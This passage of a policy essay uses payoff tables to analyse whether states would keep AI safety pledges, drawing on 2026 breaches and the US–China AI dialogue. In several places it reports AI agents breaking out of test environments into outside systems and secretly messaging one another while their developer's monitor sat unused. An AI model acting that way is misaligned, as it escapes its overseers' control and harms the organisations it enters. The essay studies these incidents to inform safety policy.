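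Between these extremes, a disaster can be very large and still spare the state that caused it, as in the earlier example of a program that breaks into foreign power grids. The value of s rises when the cheater can't keep the damage out, as with a pandemic or the collapse of a financial system that both states use.

Two equally dangerous systems can therefore give a cheater very different reasons to be careful. Suppose each system has a 35% chance of causing a disaster in which the complier loses 100.

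| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a disaster that costs both states 100 | 35% | 5% |
| Chance of a disaster that costs the complier 100 and the cheater 20 | 0% | 30% |
| Complier's expected loss from disaster | 35 | 35 |
| Cheater's expected loss from disaster | 35 | 11 |
| Does the cheater gain by cheating an honest rival? | No | Yes |

Anyone who argues that shared risk will keep states honest has to show both that the chance of disaster is high and that the disaster would harm the state that cheated.

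Even frequent small accidents add very little to the deterrent. If an untested system also had a 50% chance of causing a minor breach, with a loss of 1 to its owner, the owner's expected loss would rise by only 0.5. The chance of a total catastrophe would still have to be above 17.5%, down from 18%, for the owner to keep its pledge.

### What developers and governments may learn

Minor accidents might have more effect by changing what governments believe about the larger danger. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face breach as a "warning shot" for itself and the world. After the run of breaches, Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, supported him.

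Australia's government, itself a victim, plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would require companies to report such breaches, with a regulator that could impose large penalties. That would make a future accident more expensive for the developer, even if all the damage occurred outside the developer's home country, as long as Australia could enforce the penalty.

The breaches seem to have had less effect on the US president. According to ETV Bharat, Donald Trump rejected limits on AI development and said he was more concerned about losing the American lead over China. Later that month, his government nevertheless announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents.

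AI companies could also draw the opposite lesson from the breaches, that accidents are tolerable. The best evidence for this is OpenAI's experience in July. After its agents knocked out the internal software service, its security team closed one known security gap, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted the evaluations, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage didn't know the agents had been secretly exchanging messages, although another team had seen signs of it in May. That suggests poor communication more than a decision to accept the risk.

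Google's reaction fits the second lesson better. It decided it did not need to announce its three breaches because Gemini had stopped and its safety checks had worked as intended. That may be a fair description, but a company that reasons this way has little cause to raise its estimate of the danger.

It can be rational to draw either lesson. Suppose a government thinks that p, the chance that an untested system causes a catastrophe, is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.05, so its average estimate is 0.175. With s = 1, that is just too low to stop it from cheating. It then learns that AI agents are breaking out of their test environments, which it considers twice as likely if p is 0.3. Its estimate rises to about 0.22, and it would now keep its word to an honest rival.

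But the government also sees that ten of these breakouts ended without a catastrophe. If it believes each had a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe under the higher figure and a 1% chance under the lower, its estimate falls to about 0.16, so it would cheat again.

The second step is much weaker than the first when the evidence is the 2026 breaches. An agent hunting for test answers or health statistics was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe, so we can learn almost nothing about more capable systems from the fact that none did. The agents' escape is more informative, because future tests will have to contain stronger agents. A careful government should therefore be more worried after the breaches. Actual governments' reactions will depend partly on who explains the breaches to them, and the developers who know most about the breaches also have the most to lose from new restrictions.

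### Danger from the tests themselves

In the pledge example, only an untested system is dangerous. But the breaches at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude and Gemini entered happened during security tests of the kind that a safety pledge might well require.

If testing is risky, a state has less reason to do it. Suppose a state that tests still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, because its system might escape during the tests. With s = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the threshold for resisting the temptation to cheat rises from 0.18 to about 0.24, so at p = 0.2 both states would go back to cheating.

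That may exaggerate the problem, because a state that skips the tests still faces the risks of building and running such a system. OpenAI's agents had already found ways onto the internet during training in May, and the agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing ordinary research.

The risk of testing can also be reduced. OpenAI already had software that monitored its models' reasoning for misbehaviour, but didn't run it on these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Running it would surely have cost less than the delays that followed. A pledge to test AI systems should therefore also specify how to contain and monitor them during the tests. Otherwise, a state could keep its pledge and still cause the accident the pledge was meant to prevent.

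## The US–China AI dialogue: what cheating on its promises would bring

After the breaches of summer 2026, the United States and China agreed to talk about the dangers of AI and to open a line for reporting accidents. American officials have since described further understandings on testing and on military AI. The two governments have not promised each other anything as specific as a way to contain AI systems during tests, but these early steps suggest which safety pledges they might make. Each pledge would create a different incentive to cheat.

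### What the two governments have agreed

Both countries had already signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which recognised that advanced AI could do serious harm and called for cooperation. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, voluntarily committed to managing the most severe risks of their models.

The two governments' first written results of 2026 came from President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September. The official Chinese list, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a communication channel for AI incidents and an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November. The White House text, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Kelly,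 Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called there for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism.

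The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. No written statement after the talks mentioned this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

| Subject | Who has stated it | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Talks on AI risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing | An agreement to meet |
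| A channel for AI incidents | Both governments, in writing | An agreement to set one up |
| Exchanging methods for testing models | Bessent, in a speech | One side's expectation |
| Keeping AI in general under human control | Xi, in Shenzhen | A call for cooperation |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent, in an interview | One side's account of a spoken agreement |

Nothing in the table is a binding duty to test, control or report anything.

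The last row warrants some caution because an American account of what Xi agreed to may go further than the Chinese one. In September, Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would say only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. Still, Xi's words in Shenzhen make an understanding on military AI plausible.

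By 4 December, neither government seems to have published an account of the exchange planned for November. The two militaries were still working on a separate memorandum on preventing accidents. Progress was slow because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

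### Testing models before release

If the two sides only exchange testing methods, as Bessent expects, cheating would mean taking the rival's methods and holding back one's own best ones. That would often be a mistake. Suppose State A has a test that would find a fault in State B's systems, and B could use it to lower the chance of a catastrophe from 20% to 15%. If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for A, sending the test is worth 5 to A. If describing the test gives away secrets worth only 1, A should send it whatever B does, so this is a harmony game. It stops being one if the test reveals enough about A's systems to help B catch up.

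But B might never run the test. A government could attend every meeting, collect every method and use none of them, without breaking any promise.

A real testing pledge would require each state to run agreed tests and act on the results. A state could cheat by skipping a test, hiding a bad result or training a model to pass without fixing the fault. It could also exploit the phrase "before their release" by testing every public model while running an untested one in its laboratories or armed forces. A pledge limited to releases would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to release it.

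That loophole matters because a public model is easier to check than a secret internal one. A rival can run the same tests on a public model. The rival may miss a fault that only the developer could find, but it will probably notice careless work within weeks and hurry its own model out, so the lead from cheating is small. With a secret internal system, the lead could last much longer.

Suppose the lead is worth 2 if the model is public and 10 if it is secret, and the other state loses the same amount by falling behind. The other numbers are the same as in the pledge example, with p, the chance that an untested system causes a catastrophe, set at 0.15.

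| p = 0.15 | Public model | Secret internal system |
|---|---|---|
| Complying beside a complier | −8 | −8 |
| Cheating beside a complier | −13 | −5 |
| Complying beside a cheater | −25 | −33 |
| Cheating beside a cheater | −27.75 | −27.75 |
| Game | Harmony game | Prisoner's dilemma |

Each state keeps its promises about public models but breaks those about secret systems, even though the shared risk is the same in both columns. If its rival cheats, a state that complies is 17 worse off with a public model and 25 worse off with a secret system, and the shared risk accounts for 15 of the loss in each case. With a secret system, the complying state does about 5 worse than if it had cheated too.

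A pledge to test only publicly released AI systems would be easier to keep, but it would leave out the systems that states have most reason to hide. A pledge that covered internal systems would require inspectors in the laboratories or some other way to confirm that a state had run the tests.

### Keeping humans in charge of military AI

Bessent described the military understanding in two ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a single target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would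 work.

The clearest case of cheating would be to let an AI system launch a major attack by itself. A state could cheat more subtly by keeping an officer at the controls but giving the officer only a few seconds to approve whatever the system recommends. Inspectors would struggle to prove either, because the state could switch human approval on for the inspection and off again afterwards.

A cheater gains speed. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their opponents. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition". If Liao is right, Bessent's view is too optimistic, because an army that waits for a human to decide could lose a battle.

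A state that cheats can be harmed even if its AI never damages anything at home. If the AI mistakes a radar fault for an attack and fires, the other state may fire back. In the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, by contrast, the developer's country suffered almost none of the direct damage.

Suppose each state would lose 1,000 in a war. If only one state lets AI launch major attacks without human approval, there is a 1% chance that a mistake starts a war. That state gains 15 from reacting faster, and the other loses 15. If both states do it, neither is faster, but the chance of war rises to 10% because their systems can react to each other before anyone steps in.

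| | B keeps humans in charge | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps humans in charge | 0, 0 | −25, 5 |
| A cheats | 5, −25 | −100, −100 |

If B keeps its word, A gains 5 by cheating. If B cheats, A gets −25 by complying and −100 by cheating. Game theorists call this game chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. In each of the table's two equilibria, one state cheats and the other still complies.

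Trusting its rival gives a state a reason to comply in an assurance game but a reason to cheat in chicken. With these payoffs, a state should cheat only if it is more than about 94% sure that its rival is honest, because it would gain 5 if it were right and lose 75 if it were wrong. Inspections that proved each side's honesty could therefore tempt the other to cheat. Secrecy is also dangerous, because two states that each wrongly trusted the other could both cheat and end up with the worst result in the table.

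The game depends on how much each autonomous system adds to the chance of war. If one system brought a 2% chance of war instead of 1%, a lone cheater would get −5, and each state would do best to comply whatever the other did. If the chance were 1% with one system and only 2% with two, both states would cheat, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Nobody has measured these chances, and Liao says concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start or worsen a war are still lacking. The two governments could sensibly use the dialogue to work some out together, since if they both saw the danger of automatic escalation, they would at least know not to cheat at the same time.

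Such a promise may also fail without anyone deciding to break it. Liao warns that unless the limits are clear, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the AI recommends. Nuclear weapons are an easier case, because few people can order their use and the decision is unmistakable. Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that humans should make that decision. Yang (2026) writes in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that this principle has stood ever since.

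### Reporting an accident

Bessent said that either side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). This would not oblige either side to send a warning. The public statements also don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel is for now just an open line between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier.

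If the two states promised to report serious incidents, a cheater would hide one, for different reasons than a state that skips a test. Skipping a test saves time and may put the state ahead, but it makes an accident more likely. A state that hides an incident does so after the accident has happened, to avoid embarrassment, awkward questions and perhaps a pause in its research. Meanwhile, the other state loses time it could have used to disconnect its hospitals, change its passwords or warn its companies.

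Suppose each state has one accident that spreads to the other. The victim loses 10 if it is warned and 50 if it isn't. The state that sends a warning loses 5 through embarrassment and exposed secrets.

| | B reports | B hides |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | −15, −15 | −55, −10 |
| A hides | −10, −55 | −50, −50 |

Each state loses 5 less by hiding than by reporting, whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that reports loses 40 more if its rival hides than if its rival reports, entirely because its own defenders start late, but its decision to report still accounts for only 5 of its losses.

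The same game becomes a harmony game if staying silent about an accident harms a state more than it helps. For example, the victim might mistake the accident for a deliberate attack and retaliate. If silence carried a 2% chance of retaliation that caused a loss of 400, it would add an expected loss of 8, more than the 5 it saved. Each state would then report its accidents whether or not its rival did.

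States have most reason to report the accidents that look most like attacks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the two sides would probably concentrate on accidents that do serious physical or economic damage, such as a hospital having to close because an AI system attacked its computers by mistake. His colleague Melanie Sisson said that both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems. In both cases, reporting would be in the reporting state's own interest.

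It would be less so if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country, the case that Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks likely to trigger a warning. If the agent did little damage and the victim did not notice, as several of the victims in 2026 did not, it would be tempting to give no warning.

Repetition should help more here than in a race to AGI, because no single accident is likely to settle the contest. Suppose a state hides one accident, and its rival, if it finds out, hides its own next accident in return. The first state saves 5 but risks losing 40, so hiding is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is below 12.5%. Withholding more than one warning in return could deter hiding even if discovery were less likely. But withholding warnings is dangerous, because the next accident might be one that neither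 side can stop alone. A penalty that left the channel open, such as a trade sanction, would be safer.

Sanctions should punish the failure to report an accident, not the accident itself. If every warning led to a sanction of 10, sending one would lower a country's payoff by 15 instead of 5, and even the accident that looked like an attack would no longer be worth reporting. Triolo makes the related point that how long the channel lasts depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

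A government can also fail to warn its rival about an accident because it doesn't know about the accident itself. Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring their own AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to tell the other side. Without such rules, a company can hide an accident from both governments, and the rival can't tell whether the company's government withheld a warning in bad faith or didn't know.

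Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A state could attack deliberately and then use the channel to report the attack as an accident. The victim would need technical evidence to tell the difference, and a line between two senior politicians is unlikely to provide it. That is a good reason to add the dedicated technical staff that Triolo recommends.

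### What the leaders' words reveal

Whether either state would cheat on these promises depends on how much it wants to win the AI race and to avoid catastrophe. Its leaders' public statements are some evidence of this. In September, Bessent said that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race, and that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026).

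Suppose he meant this literally, and the United States counted defeat and catastrophe each as a loss of 100. If both states tested honestly, both would still build AI, and there might be a 30% chance that China pulled away. If the United States could reduce that chance to 10% by skipping its own tests, it would gain 20, compared with the 10 that the lead was worth in the pledge example. The chance of catastrophe needed to keep the United States honest would rise from 18% to 28%. Fear of defeat wouldn't rule out a pledge, but the shared danger would have to be considerably greater to support one.

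Bessent was speaking at an event hosted by Breitbart, a conservative news outlet. Two months later, he told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries would have to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership". He probably presented the part of his view that suited each audience.

Trump's statements suggest that his government expects large benefits from AI and sees little danger. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and called the technology "almost completely good", though with "some bad elements" that people had to watch. Before the September summit he had written that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). If Trump thinks the danger is slight, shared risk will do little to stop his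 government from cheating. But he may still accept a narrow promise between two countries while opposing global rules, and his government did agree to the incident channel.

Xi has called for human control of AI at least twice, in Washington and in Shenzhen. He may fear losing control of it. The calls would also make sense as strategy, since China is behind and would gain if fear of AI slowed the United States down. They commit China to little, and they are in tension with the Chinese military's interest in faster decisions.

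Risky actions show a government's priorities better than its words do. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The United States was willing to risk a trade dispute to protect its lead. Yet it still licenses sales to China of the H200, an advanced chip made by the American company Nvidia. Washington therefore seems to value its lead highly but to care about other things too, unless it allows the sales because it believes they will slow China's own chipmakers.

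For AI safety, a costly action might be a law requiring a country's own companies to report accidents or submit to inspections. The law would impose expense and delay on those companies, so a rival could take it more seriously than another call for human control.

### How much the dialogue could achieve

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. The Leuven model supports his pessimism, since it found that a moderate lead was sometimes worse for a pledge than no lead or a large one.

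At the Beijing summit in May, where the two sides discussed AI guardrails, Bessent said that China was interested in the subject because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The American lead may explain why China came to the talks, but it doesn't show that China would keep a promise to test, since a state that joins because it is behind also has the most to gain by secretly catching up.

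Yang has a different objection to the incident channel. He thinks people wrongly judge it against the hotline Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Few states have nuclear weapons, and they keep them in known places under clear chains of command, whereas AI models spread widely. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, Chinese models' share of traffic grew from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies use them too. Yang therefore compares AI risk to a pathogen and wants an early-warning system instead of a symbolic hotline.

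The comparison with disease outbreaks is helpful for accidents. A faulty model used by companies all over the world could cause harm in many places at once, and a call between two politicians would not reach most of the people who needed to act. A state that reports an AI accident risks embarrassment, much as a country that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and visitors. But unlike letting a disease spread, skipping AI tests may put a state ahead of its rivals. An early-warning system would limit the damage from accidents but would not remove the temptation to skip tests.

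Supporters of the dialogue have modest hopes for it. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic short-term goal is for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI and what each can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. McGuire, too, thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

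A government that underestimates the danger may distrust general warnings from its rival. A detailed report of the rival's own accident is more convincing, because it is embarrassing to send and the government's engineers can check their own systems for the same fault. If each government learned from the other's accidents, the incident channel might do more to support a future testing pledge than any statement about human control.
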